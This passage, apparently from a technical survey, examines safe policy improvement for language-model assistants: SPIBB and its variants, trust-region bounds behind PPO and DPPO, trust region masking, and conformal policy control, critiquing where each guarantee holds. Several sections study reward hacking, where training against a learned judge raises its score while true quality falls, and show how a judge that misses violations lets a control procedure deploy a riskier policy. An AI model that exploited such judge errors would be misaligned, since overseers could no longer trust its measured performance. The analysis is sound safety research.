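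Ordinary planning on the estimated model improved on the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of runs fell below the baseline, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large log contains them only once or twice, and a single lucky outcome can make such an action look excellent. The "only lower" variant stayed above the baseline in its worst 1% of runs. The version the theorem covers did slightly less well, and fell below the baseline only with 10 trajectories and a low threshold. With a threshold of 20, both were safe and still came close to the optimum on large datasets.

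The closest competitor, Petrik and colleagues' reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), subtracts κ/√N from the reward of an action with N visits. With κ = 0.003, its mean performance matched that of the best SPIBB version, though some runs on small datasets were catastrophic. At 0.004 the policy avoided the goal, and at 0.002 the penalty had almost no effect. The method's theory requires a κ of about 100 on this grid, roughly 33,000 times the value that worked.

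A second set of experiments used random MDPs with 50 states (25 according to the appendix) and baselines of varying quality. With a poor baseline, almost any change helped, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. With a baseline 90% of the way from random to optimal behaviour, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in their worst 1% of runs. "Safe" allows for some loss here. Laroche and colleagues still regard a drop of half the remaining gap between baseline and optimum as good, which at this baseline is 5% of the distance from random to optimal. They say the theory predicts such a loss, but at a threshold of 10 their theorem allows a loss of any size, so the small drop in these experiments doesn't confirm the bound.

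SPIBB-DQN extends the idea to states that never repeat exactly. It trains a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that predicts the return of each action, under the same copying rule. Instead of counting visits, it uses pseudo-counts, which give each logged use of an action more weight the closer its state was to the current one. The test task was to steer a simulated helicopter to a corner using nine thrust settings. An ordinary DQN performed much worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline's mean at every threshold of 1 or more, and its average over the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. No theorem covers this version, and its pseudo-counts depend on a distance measure chosen to suit the task.

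### A budget in place of a threshold

A hard threshold treats an action with 19 visits as unknown and one with 20 as fully known. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, give each state an error budget ε instead:

Σ over actions of e(x, a) · | c(a|x) − b(a|x) | ≤ ε.

Changing an action's probability now uses more of the budget ε when the logs contain fewer examples of that action. One of their theorems limits the loss to εV_max/(1 − γ), so a tolerance of 0.1 in the grid example requires ε = 0.005. The policy can then move about 6 percentage points of probability between two actions with 10,000 visits each, but only about 0.4 points from an action with 10 visits to one with 10,000. In the experiments with random MDPs, the best settings of ε were between 0.5 and 2. At those settings, the formula allows a loss of 10 to 40,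 although returns in these tasks are at most 1.

That theorem applies only if, in every state of the estimated model, the new policy's actions have an average value at least as high as the baseline's. The full algorithm does not enforce this condition, so its safety claim depends on a second theorem, which assumes that uncertainty cannot grow too fast from one step to the next. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, show that this assumption fails in general. Their counterexample is a state with one action that leads to n end states with equal probability. In the logs, the visits to the first state are split among the n end states, so the average uncertainty there is at least √n times larger, while the assumption allows it to grow only by a factor of less than 1/γ. At γ = 0.95, two end states are enough to violate the assumption.

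The counterexample invalidates the proof but does not show that the algorithm is harmful. Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by enforcing the missing condition, and proved that the repaired version is safe. A different modification, without a safety proof, performed best among the SPIBB methods on their two benchmarks. They also checked the provably safe algorithms' bounds in practice and concluded that they become useful only with huge amounts of data.

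### When nobody knows the baseline

SPIBB copies probabilities, so it needs to know them. An operator can read them off a language model, but not off the human staff whose conversations may fill the logs. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the baseline from the frequency of each action in each state. This adds

( 2R_max / (1 − γ) ) · √( ( 3|X||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′) ) / 2N )

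to the tolerance, where R_max is the largest single reward, N is the number of trajectories, and the failure probability rises by 2δ′. No choice of threshold can reduce this term. Otherwise, as the paper points out, one could take an empty dataset, declare that an optimal policy had produced it, and receive a guarantee of matching that policy. On the grid with δ′ = 0.025, keeping the extra term below 0.1 takes about 25 million trajectories.

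Results were again much better in practice than in theory. The team trained each method on 1,000 helicopter datasets of each size, and also tested SPIBB with a neural network that had learned to imitate the baseline. The baseline's mean score was 2.27.

| Method | Mean, 3,000 steps | Runs above baseline | Mean, 10,000 steps | Runs above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-DQN (no safeguard) | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |
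| RaMDP | 0.37 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 87.6% |
| SPIBB, known baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| Soft-SPIBB, known baseline | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| SPIBB, imitated baseline | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB, imitated baseline | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |

The imitated baseline was a weak policy, with a mean of 1.47 on the smaller datasets and 1.88 on the larger ones. Soft-SPIBB still improved on the true baseline in most runs. SPIBB's thresholds were between 1 and 3 pseudo-visits.

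### Tighter bounds and larger problems

The term 2^|X| in the theorem allows for an action that could lead to any state, so the sufficient count grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. Wienhöft and colleagues reduce this growth to logarithmic by rewriting each action with many possible outcomes as a chain of two-way choices. The first choice is between the first outcome and all the others, the next is between the second outcome and the rest, and so on. The rewriting happens only in the proof, so SPIBB itself runs unchanged.

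The benefit is greatest in large problems. With 10,000 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the 2^|X| term makes up over 99% of the logarithm in the original count. In the 25-state grid, deleting the term would still leave about 2.7 million visits per pair, because the tolerance and horizon contribute the factor of 320,000 regardless of the number of states.

Bounds of this kind do not help an assistant whose states are whole conversations. Almost every conversation is unique, so exact counts never reach the threshold and SPIBB copies the baseline everywhere. The operator has to decide which conversations are similar enough to count together, and the guarantee does not cover that decision. Simão and colleagues name the lack of good methods for measuring such uncertainty as the main limitation of the approach. The existing pseudo-counts come from research on exploration, where an occasional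 overestimate of familiarity is tolerable. In SPIBB, a single overestimate can let the new policy depart from the baseline on an action with too little data.

### Familiar actions with wrong scores

Petrik and colleagues assume that the true reward is known. Laroche and colleagues estimate it by averaging logged rewards, and their proof relies on this average approaching the true reward as visits accumulate. With a learned judge, the average approaches the judge's expected score instead. A visit count measures how often an action appears in the data, so a frequent action counts as safe to optimise even if the judge always scores it wrongly.

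In the earlier example, the judge overrates reassuring replies by 0.5. If we treat all prompts as one state, about 1,000 of 10,000 logged replies are reassuring, far above a threshold of 20, so SPIBB can move all the probability to reassuring replies. The expected judge score then rises from 0.55 to 0.89, while the true value falls from 0.50 to 0.39. With only 150 logged replies, about 15 would be reassuring and SPIBB would keep the baseline unchanged, so in this example collecting more data removes the protection. Soft-SPIBB and RaMDP have the same weakness, because their error terms and penalties also shrink as visits accumulate.

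Copying the baseline helps protect against evaluator errors on unfamiliar behaviour. If the evaluator gives high scores to text that the baseline almost never writes, SPIBB cannot make that text more likely. In the one-step case, all of the change in evaluator error therefore comes from frequent actions. The protection is weaker in longer conversations, because changes at familiar steps can lead the assistant more often into the unfamiliar states where the errors are.

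An operator could also lower the scores of replies about which the judge is uncertain, but this works only if that uncertainty is high where the judge is wrong. A more direct repair would be to count oracle labels instead of visits and average those labels instead of the judge's scores, so that the theorem applies to true reward again. Large errors on common actions take few labels to find. The judge in this example is wrong by 0.5 about reassuring replies, and by Hoeffding's inequality, the average of 100 labels between 0 and 1 is within 0.14 of their true value with 95% confidence.

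## Limiting the size of each update

While SPIBB restricts where a policy may change, other methods restrict how far it may move in a single update, and collect new data with the updated policy before the next one. The baseline b is then the policy that produced the latest batch of data, so it changes with each update. The safety argument depends on an exact formula for the difference in value between two policies.

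### The performance difference lemma

The advantage A(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the baseline, minus V_b(s), the baseline's expected return from s. In any state, actions sampled from the baseline have an average advantage of zero.

Now let the candidate c handle a conversation, write r_t for the reward at step t, and add up

Σ γ^t · [ r_t + γV_b(s_{t+1}) − V_b(s_t) ]

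over the steps. Every V_b term except the first cancels against its neighbour, so the sum is the conversation's return minus V_b(s₀). Given the state and the action, the average of the bracket is A(s_t, a_t). Averaging over the candidate's conversations therefore gives

V(c) − V(b) = E_c[ Σ γ^t · A(s_t, a_t) ].

Kakade and Langford (2002) built a training method on this formula, the performance difference lemma, in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The operator can estimate the advantages from the baseline's data, but the formula averages them over the states the candidate would reach. Practical methods change only the states, using the baseline's instead, and the result is the surrogate gain, L.

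The substitution can go badly wrong. Suppose the delivery assistant makes two decisions about a refund request, and its chance of solving the problem depends on both:

| | Confirm details, then refund | Refund at once |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.6 (baseline) | 0.7 |
| Skip the lookup | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Taking either shortcut alone saves time, and the remaining check still catches mistakes. A candidate that takes both has a surrogate gain of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, but its true change is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. Refunding at once has an advantage of −0.6 after a skipped lookup, which the surrogate leaves out because the baseline never skips the lookup.

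### Mixing the old policy with the new

Kakade and Langford's method, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way. At every step, the updated policy follows the new policy with probability α and the old one otherwise. In the example, its value is

0.6 + 0.2α − 0.7α².

The linear term is the surrogate gain. The quadratic term comes from conversations in which the assistant takes both shortcuts. The mixture beats the baseline for any α between 0 and 2/7, with the largest gain, 0.014, at α = 1/7.

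The same reasoning works in general. Let g(s) be the new policy's average advantage in state s, ε its largest absolute value, and Ā its discounted average over the states the baseline visits. With probability (1 − α)^t, the mixture has followed the old policy at all t earlier steps, and its states then have the baseline's distribution. Otherwise g could be as low as −ε instead of as high as ε. The chance of this is at most αt, and the mixture acts on g only a fraction α of the time, so the shortfall at step t is at most 2α²εt. Summing over steps with the discount gives

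V(mixture) − V(b) ≥ αĀ/(1 − γ) − 2α²γε/(1 − γ)².

For small α the first term dominates, so whenever Ā is positive some mixture is certain to improve. The bound is highest at α = Ā(1 − γ)/(4γε), where it guarantees a gain of Ā²/(8γε).

The guaranteed gains are tiny. With γ = 0.95, Ā = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, the surrogate gain from a full switch is 0.2. The best α is 0.00066, which means following the new policy at about one step in 1,500, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00007. Raising the value by 0.01 would take about 150 such updates.

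The guarantee also assumes correct advantages. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) warns that the method might not improve the policy if the value estimates are far off, although more trial runs from each state make them more accurate. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version of the method keeps its per-step guarantee under function approximation, which replaces a table of values with a fitted model such as a neural network.

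### From trust regions to clipping

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks because each update adds another policy to store. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which extends the argument to any candidate that stays close to the baseline. *Safe Policy Iteration* gives the intuition that similar policies produce similar state distributions, so the old policy's action values remain a good guide to the new policy's performance.

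The total variation between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Let D be its largest value in any state, and ξ the largest absolute advantage. In any one state, the candidate's average advantage is then at most 2ξD in size. After t steps, the two policies' state distributions differ by at most tD. The surrogate's error at step t is at most twice the product of these, or 4ξtD², and summing gives

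V(c) − V(b) ≥ L − 4ξγD²/(1 − γ)².

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the same constant, 4. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 2, which is too small because the true loss exceeds the penalty with 2 in some two-step problems with a low discount factor.

With γ = 0.95 and ξ = 1, the penalty is 1,520 × D². A candidate that moves 10% of the probability in a single state incurs a penalty of about 15, in a task where returns may never exceed 1. TRPO therefore maximises L under a fixed limit on the divergence, chosen by the operator. The limit can apply to the KL divergence instead, because the square of total variation is at most half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality).

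Solving that constrained problem takes second-order information, which is hard to compute for large models. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, needs only ordinary gradients. It maximises the average of

min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) · A ),

where the ratio is the importance ratio of the sampled action and "clip" moves any value outside the range to its nearest end. When an action has a positive advantage, raising its ratio beyond 1.2 no longer improves the objective. The same applies to pushing the ratio below 0.8 when the advantage is negative. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common variant for language models, estimates the advantage as a response's reward minus the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

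PPO keeps the surrogate objective and the aim of staying near the policy that produced the data. It drops the penalty term and the limit on the worst state, so the theorem no longer applies. Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability ratio beyond the clipping range, but updates for other actions can still push it out of that range.

PPO also measures distance from a single sampled action, whereas total variation is half the average of |ratio − 1| over actions drawn from the baseline. Qi and colleagues show that a single sample can be very misleading for a language model, which chooses among a very large vocabulary of tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside PPO's allowed range, although it moves only about 1% of the total probability. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19%, but the ratio is 0.808,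 which is within the range.

### Bounds for long responses

A response of T tokens is a sequence of T actions, each taken in a context made up of the prompt and the tokens so far. The reward, between 0 and 1, comes at the end, without discounting. The exact change in expected reward is the average over the baseline's responses of

R · ( ratio₁ × … × ratio_T − 1 ).

This is the importance weighting of the release test, and it has the same trouble with extreme weights. The surrogate gain replaces the product with a sum:

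R · [ (ratio₁ − 1) + … + (ratio_T − 1) ].

For 100 tokens with ratios of 1.1, the product of the ratios is about 13,800, while the sum of their differences from 1 is 10. The surrogate varies much less but is accurate only when the ratios stay very close to 1.

Without discounting, the argument behind TRPO's bound limits the surrogate's error to 2T(T − 1)D². For 4,096 tokens and D = 0.01, this penalty is about 3,350. The expected reward can't change by more than 1, so the bound rules out no possible change. The penalty is below 1 only when D is below about 0.00017.

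Qi and colleagues also prove a bound whose penalty grows only in proportion to length. The penalty is four times the expected sum of the per-token total variations, which is 164 here. But this bound cannot certify an improvement at any length. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, the surrogate gain is at most twice that sum, so subtracting the penalty always leaves zero or less.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives tighter bounds by limiting how far the contexts can drift apart. Its example uses 4,096 tokens, a per-token KL divergence of at most 0.0001 and D = 0.005. For whole responses, the KL divergence is 0.01 and the total variation is 0.05.

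| Bound | Limit on the drift in contexts | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Add D for every earlier token | 839 |
| Coupling | The same, but never more than 1 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker-marginal | Add the KL divergences, then take a square root | 24.7 |
| Mixed | Use the total variation of whole responses | 4.1 |

The paper claims the first "non-vacuous" guarantee of improvement for long responses. In its example, the new error bound is 4.1, compared with 1,677 for the classical bound when only the KL limit is known. This example doesn't support the claim, because an error of 4.1 is still larger than any possible change in expected reward. The example also assumes that whole responses differ by a total variation of 0.05, which already means the expected reward cannot change by more than 0.05. The new bound is 82 times weaker than that simple limit. The mixed bound is 4TD times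 the whole-response total variation, so it beats the simple limit only when D is below 0.00006. Guarantees for smaller updates exist, but nobody has shown that useful training steps fit within them.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

These bounds compare the candidate with the policy that generated the responses. In language-model training, one program usually generates the text and another computes the gradients. Even with identical weights, the two programs can give the same token different probabilities, so the ratios can differ from 1 before any update.

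Li and colleagues describe three causes of the mismatch between the generator and the trainer. First, the two programs use different numerical precision, and because computers round after each operation, adding the same numbers in a different order can also give a slightly different total. Second, mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, can amplify a rounding difference by choosing different sub-networks. Third, the generator can keep writing with old weights after the trainer has updated them.

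In the paper's example, switching sub-networks changes a token's probability between 0.9 and 0.001. If the generator assigned 0.001 and the trainer 0.9, the ratio is 900. PPO does not clip high ratios when the advantage is negative, so a numerical discrepancy between the two systems can dominate the update.

Qi and colleagues compared methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy in training. Methods without a trust region developed a growing mismatch between the generator and the trainer, then collapsed. A version of PPO that measured its ratios against probabilities recomputed by the trainer also collapsed. Measuring them against the generator's probabilities kept training stable, and the team estimates that skipping the recomputation reduces the computation needed for training by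 about 25%.

Blocking at most 0.5% of updates was enough to stabilise an unstable method. The blocked updates were those that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more in a response with a negative advantage. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to stabilise training.

### Discarding whole responses

Li and colleagues' trust region masking compares the two policies' full token distributions at every position in a response. If the KL divergence exceeds a threshold at any position, the method excludes the whole response from the update. Li and colleagues argue that masking single tokens isn't enough because it leaves the two policies as far apart as before.

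Discarding whole responses also leaves the divergence unchanged, as the paper acknowledges. Its theorem requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context the model can reach. The mask removes nothing when this condition holds, and the bound is invalid when it fails, even if the mask removes very few responses. The share of accepted responses therefore tests the assumption, and the paper recommends keeping that share above 70%.

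A second theorem drops the assumption but subtracts the share of rejected responses, along with other terms, from the guaranteed gain. At 70% acceptance, the rejected share alone lowers the guarantee by 0.30. Longer responses are rejected more often. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, 96% of 400-token responses pass, compared with 66% of 4,096-token responses.

The experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Token-level clipping worsened the mismatch and lowered the score, whereas masking kept training stable and the score rising. The paper plots these results as curves but gives no final scores. The masking threshold was 0.05, which is 500 times the value in the illustration. At that threshold, the bounds that use only per-token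 limits allow an error of about 2,580 for a 4,096-token response. The runs are evidence that masking helps against mismatch, but they do not test the guarantee.

### Measuring divergence instead of ratios

Qi and colleagues' divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) keeps PPO's token-by-token approach but changes the measure of distance. It blocks an update if the distribution at that token's position has already moved too far and the update would push the token's ratio further from 1. Computing the full divergence takes too much memory, so the usual version groups together all tokens except the sampled one. The total variation is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. With a threshold of 0.15, this measure catches a drop from 0.99 to 0.80 but permits a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01.

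The shortcut never overestimates the true divergence but can underestimate it, so staying below the threshold does not guarantee a small update. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same. In five large experiments with Qwen3 models on about 13,000 mathematics problems, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and had better final performance on AIME problems. GRPO collapsed in one of these experiments. The main runs used a threshold of 0.2 and responses of up to 16,384 tokens. At that threshold and maximum length, the classical penalty is about 21 million.

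Cai and colleagues prove a version of TRPO's bound for a family of divergences that includes total variation, KL, χ² and Hellinger. For each divergence, they find the largest constant C for which the divergence is always at least C times the squared total variation, D². They then replace D² in TRPO's penalty with the divergence divided by C. This replacement is never smaller than D², so the new bound is never tighter than TRPO's.

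The practical gain came from how the method estimates the divergence. PPO's rule uses the sampled token's ratio alone. The "atomic" estimate multiplies the token's contribution by its original probability, so that a large relative change to a rare token counts for little. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each combination, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and averaged the scores over four benchmarks in each field:

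| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2 | 28.3 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DPPO | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| KL divergence, atomic estimate | 41.5 | 59.7 |

The paper says that every divergence with one of the two probability-aware estimates beat the strongest method outside its framework, but its results contain two exceptions, including DPPO in programming. Each score is an average over eight evaluation passes, so it does not show how much scores would vary between training runs. The thresholds match PPO's usual lower limit of 0.8 and do not come from the theorem. The better scores therefore support the new clipping rules as training techniques, but do not show whether any single update improved the policy.

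### What "monotonic improvement" refers to

When one of these guarantees does apply, the new policy's expected reward is at least as high as that of the policy that produced the latest data. Reward here means whatever the training maximises. The correctness of answers to mathematics problems is close to the true reward, but when training maximises a learned judge's score S, the guarantee covers S and not the true value V, as in the release test.

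Qi and colleagues observed the difference when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a learned reward model. Under DPPO, the learned reward rose from 51.32 at step 150 to 70.27 at step 450, but the later versions scored lower on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses. They call this reward hacking. They report a win rate of 80.90% for the version from step 150, against 77.05% for GRPO and 59.39% before training. The 80.90% is probably somewhat too high, because they chose that step after seeing scores on the same benchmark.

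In the one-step example with reassuring replies, the prompts do not depend on the policy, so the surrogate is exact and needs no penalty. An update that raises the share of reassuring replies by one percentage point increases the expected judge score by 0.00375 and lowers the true value by 0.00125. Halving the update halves both changes, but a long series of such updates can still move the policy far from where it started.

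## Calibrating how far a policy may depart from a safe one

People tune PPO's clipping range and DPPO's thresholds to limit the size of an update, but they can't tell from these settings how often the updated policy will break a rule. In *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator instead states an acceptable rate of violations, and data from a trusted policy determine how far a new policy may depart from the trusted one.

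The method needs a loss between 0 and a maximum B for each action. For the delivery assistant, the loss could be 1 for a reply that breaks the refund rules and 0 for any other reply. Risk is the expected loss, and the operator sets a limit α on it. The safe policy is a baseline whose risk is at most α, and the optimised policy is a candidate from any training method. The limit does not compare the candidate with the baseline, but an operator who wants that comparison can use 1 minus the reward as the loss and set α to the baseline's expected loss plus the tolerance ζ.

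### Capping the ratio and renormalising

The method caps the importance ratio between the optimised and safe policies at a number β (unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty). The constrained policy gives each action a probability proportional to

min( optimised(a|x), β · safe(a|x) ).

Suppose the assistant has three possible replies to a complaint, and β = 2:

| Reply | Safe | Optimised | Ratio | Capped | Renormalised |
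|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the delay | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| Offer a voucher | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.429 |
| Refund at once | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.286 |

The capped values add up to 0.7, and dividing them by this total turns them back into probabilities. This scales every value up, so refunds end up 2.9 times as common as under the safe policy rather than twice as common. The formula gives exactly the safe policy at β = 1/3 and the optimised policy at β = 5.

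A language model has too many possible responses to list in a table, but the assistant can still sample from the constrained policy by accepting or rejecting drafts. It drafts a reply with the optimised policy and accepts it with probability β · safe/optimised, or always if that number is above 1. In the example, it keeps 40% of the refund drafts and all the others, so it needs about 1.4 drafts per reply. Drafting from the safe policy also works and takes less computation when β is small. Neither policy needs retraining, and the same two can serve operators with different limits. The assistant may need many drafts per reply if the policies have drifted far apart. If a typical draft is 1,000 times as likely under the optimised policy as under the safe one, the assistant accepts about one draft in 500 with a cap of 2.

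### Conformal risk control

The rule for choosing β adapts a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Suppose a filter removes doubtful statements from the assistant's replies, and a threshold sets how strict the filter is. The operator has n labelled calibration cases with losses between 0 and 1, and picks the least strict threshold at which

( sum of the n losses + 1 ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for the next case, whose loss is unknown and so is assumed to be the worst possible. With 99 cases and a limit of 10%, the observed losses can total at most 9. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α for any distribution of the data, as long as the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

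If the next case were known in advance, we could choose the least strict threshold at which all 100 losses, including its own, average at most α. The next case is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss would be at most α. The real rule uses the worst possible loss for the unknown next case, so its threshold is at least as strict. If a stricter filter never raises a loss, the real rule's expected loss is also at most α.

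Without that last condition, monotonicity, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, as *Conformal Risk Control* shows. A ratio cap doesn't satisfy the condition. In the example, the share of vouchers is 30% at β = 1/3, 50% at β = 1, 43% at β = 2 and 30% at β = 5. If vouchers were the violations, the risk would rise and then fall as β increased.

### Searching from cautious to bold

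For each β, Prinster and colleagues reweight the safe policy's logged losses, as in the release test, and add a worst-case term for the next reply:

estimated risk = ( Σ wᵢℓᵢ + w_max · B ) / ( Σ wᵢ + w_max ).

Here ℓᵢ is the loss of logged reply i, wᵢ is its importance ratio between the constrained and safe policies, and w_max is the largest such ratio the next reply could have. Policies that depart further from the safe one have a larger w_max, which gives the worst-case term more weight. The search starts at the smallest β and increases it, stopping just before the estimate first exceeds α.

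Suppose explanations never break the rules, vouchers do 10% of the time and refunds 30%, and the operator's limit is 14%. If the log contains exactly the expected proportions, the estimates are:

| β | True risk | Estimate from 100 replies | Estimate from 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (safe policy) | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.153 | 0.131 |
| 5 (optimised policy) | 0.180 | 0.219 | 0.184 |

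Among these four values, the search settles on β = 1 with 100 replies and on β = 2 with 1,000.

If we estimate the risk at every β and deploy the boldest policy that looks safe, we use the same data to choose the policy and to test it. As with the release test, this favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate. If ten bold settings are all too risky and each has an independent 10% chance of looking safe, at least one looks safe 65% of the time. A search that moves from cautious settings to bolder ones, and stops at the first that looks unsafe, reaches the other nine only if the mildest of the ten looks safe, so it accepts a bad setting only 10% of the time. Real estimates come from the same log and are not independent, so the difference is smaller.

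### The theorem and its stability term

Searching in this order reduces the bias but does not remove it. A counterexample from Prinster and colleagues concerns the version of their method that tunes a threshold, as the filter does. It has three cases and four settings, and whichever case comes last, the other two lead the search to the setting where the last one has its maximum loss. The expected loss is then 1.5α. The theorem for policies therefore includes a term for how much the choice of β depends on single data points:

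expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε.

The stability term ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration example replaces another. With α = 0.14 and B = 1, the upper bound on risk is about 0.149 when ε is 0.01. If a replacement doubled or halved β half the time, ε would be 0.5 and the bound would be 0.57. At ε = 1 the bound is 1, so it does not limit the risk at all.

The theorem holds for finite samples and needs no assumption about how the loss behaves, but it does assume that the safe policy's risk is within the limit, that all the policies can produce the same actions, and that a suitable β exists. The corresponding theorem for a tuned threshold requires the loss to change smoothly with the threshold, and whether it does depends on an unknown environment. With a ratio cap, the formula itself provides the smoothness, since changing β by 1% changes each action's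 probability by at most about 1%.

In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) independently derived guarantees for tuned thresholds that also depend on stability. One of his results covers any bounded loss if the strictest threshold has zero loss. With 1,000 calibration cases and 101 candidate thresholds, it allows the risk to exceed α by about 0.075. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a margin that holds for every setting on the grid without a stability assumption, but is typically larger.

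All these guarantees limit the average risk over possible calibration sets, and none includes a failure probability δ. A procedure could meet a 10% limit by returning a harmless policy nine times out of ten and a policy that always breaks the rules the tenth time. The Seldonian test limits how often such a failure can happen, but it can only accept or reject a finished policy. Conformal policy control can take a policy that would fail the test and make it usable by keeping it closer to the safe one.

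### What happened in the experiments

The medical question-answering experiment tests the tuned-threshold method without a policy cap. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the answers, and OpenAI's newer GPT-4o split them into single claims. A filter removes claims below a confidence threshold, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. This loss is not monotone in the threshold. If the claim with the highest confidence is false and two others are true, a stricter filter can raise the false share from one third to 100%.

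Over 25 random splits of the data and 20 limits from 0.5% to 10%, the method kept the average share of false claims at or below the limit. It retained at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative replaces each loss with the worst value it takes at any stricter threshold, which restores monotonicity but is very cautious. The other gives a high-probability guarantee, which also requires more caution.

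GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, some of which a language model had written. The experiment therefore shows that the method controls how often GPT-3.5-Turbo marks claims as false. It does not directly measure medical accuracy.

The active-learning experiment tests the policy cap. A learner chooses which records to label from datasets on robot-arm movement, aircraft-wing noise and medical spending. The safe policy samples mostly typical records, while the optimised policy prefers records about which the model is uncertain. Prinster and colleagues made unusual records more likely to be infeasible, so the optimised policy tends towards violations. At α = 0.2, the method kept the violation rate at the limit while prediction error fell, and in some cases the error was lower than without control.

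Each run began with 48 records and used about ten of them for calibration. With ten records, the worst-case term takes up 9 of the 20 percentage points allowed, even at the safe policy. One infeasible record among the ten is acceptable, but two would raise the estimate to 27% and return the learner to the safe policy.

The third experiment is closest to language-model training. A 14-million-parameter model proposes sequences of 32 tokens, and a synthetic function that mimics biomolecule design scores them. A sequence is infeasible if it contains a forbidden pair of neighbouring tokens. The safe policy was trained on the results of an earlier search, and direct preference optimisation then improved it over 20 rounds. The infeasible share of outputs soon exceeded 80% without control, but followed the chosen limit with control, and scores still improved.

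Limits above 0.6 gave slightly better scores than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences. But a limit of 0.6 allows up to 60% of outputs to fail. That can be reasonable when a failure wastes one laboratory test, but it would be useless when a failure is a wrongful refund. The experiments measured violation rates but did not estimate ε, so they show that the procedure works in these tasks but not how tight the theorem's bound is.

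### Averages, shifts and approximate weights

The guarantee holds only on average over contexts and calibration sets. In the earlier log with 50,000 conversations about late orders and 12 about allergic reactions, a policy that mishandled every allergy case would add only 0.024 percentage points to the overall risk. An operator who cares about allergy cases has to calibrate on them separately, and with 12 examples the worst-case term alone is at least 7.7%.

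The distribution of contexts must also stay the same. If the refund rules change, or different customers start writing in, the operator would need new calibration data. Conversations are a further difficulty because an assistant's early replies change the messages it receives later. An operator could treat a whole conversation as one action, but the assistant cannot reject a conversation it has already had with a customer and draw another.

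In the first round, all the calibration data come from the safe policy and the weights are simple ratios. Later data come from several policies, each of which depended on earlier results. Computing the exact weights then requires summing over every possible order of the data, and 20 data points have about 2.4 quintillion orders. Prinster and colleagues instead treat past data as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. They estimate w_max as the largest ratio in a sample of outputs, which can miss a rare output with a larger ratio. The theorem covers only the exact weights.

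### When a judge labels the violations

If a learned judge labels each reply as a violation or not, the method controls the rate at which the judge flags replies. For the policy that the method deploys,

true violation rate = flagged rate + missed violations − false alarms,

with each term as a share of all replies. The bound on true risk is therefore α plus the stability term plus the share of missed violations, which the calibration data cannot reveal.

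In the three-reply example, suppose the judge catches only a third of the wrongful refunds because the replies are polite and sound official. It then flags 10% of refunds instead of 30%. The optimised policy's flagged rate is 8%, and its estimated risk is 12.4% with 100 replies and 8.5% with 1,000. Both estimates are below the 14% limit, so the search reaches β = 5 and deploys the optimised policy unchanged. Its true violation rate is 18%. With correct labels, the same search would have stopped at a policy with a true rate of 10% or 12.9%. A cap fixed in advance would still limit how much more common an unmeasured harm could become, but here the judge's labels also determine the cap.

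Human labels on the calibration set would fix this, to the extent that the labels are correct. The method needs labels only for replies the safe policy has already sent, so the operator in this example would have to label 100 or 1,000 of them.

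## Constraints on expected cost

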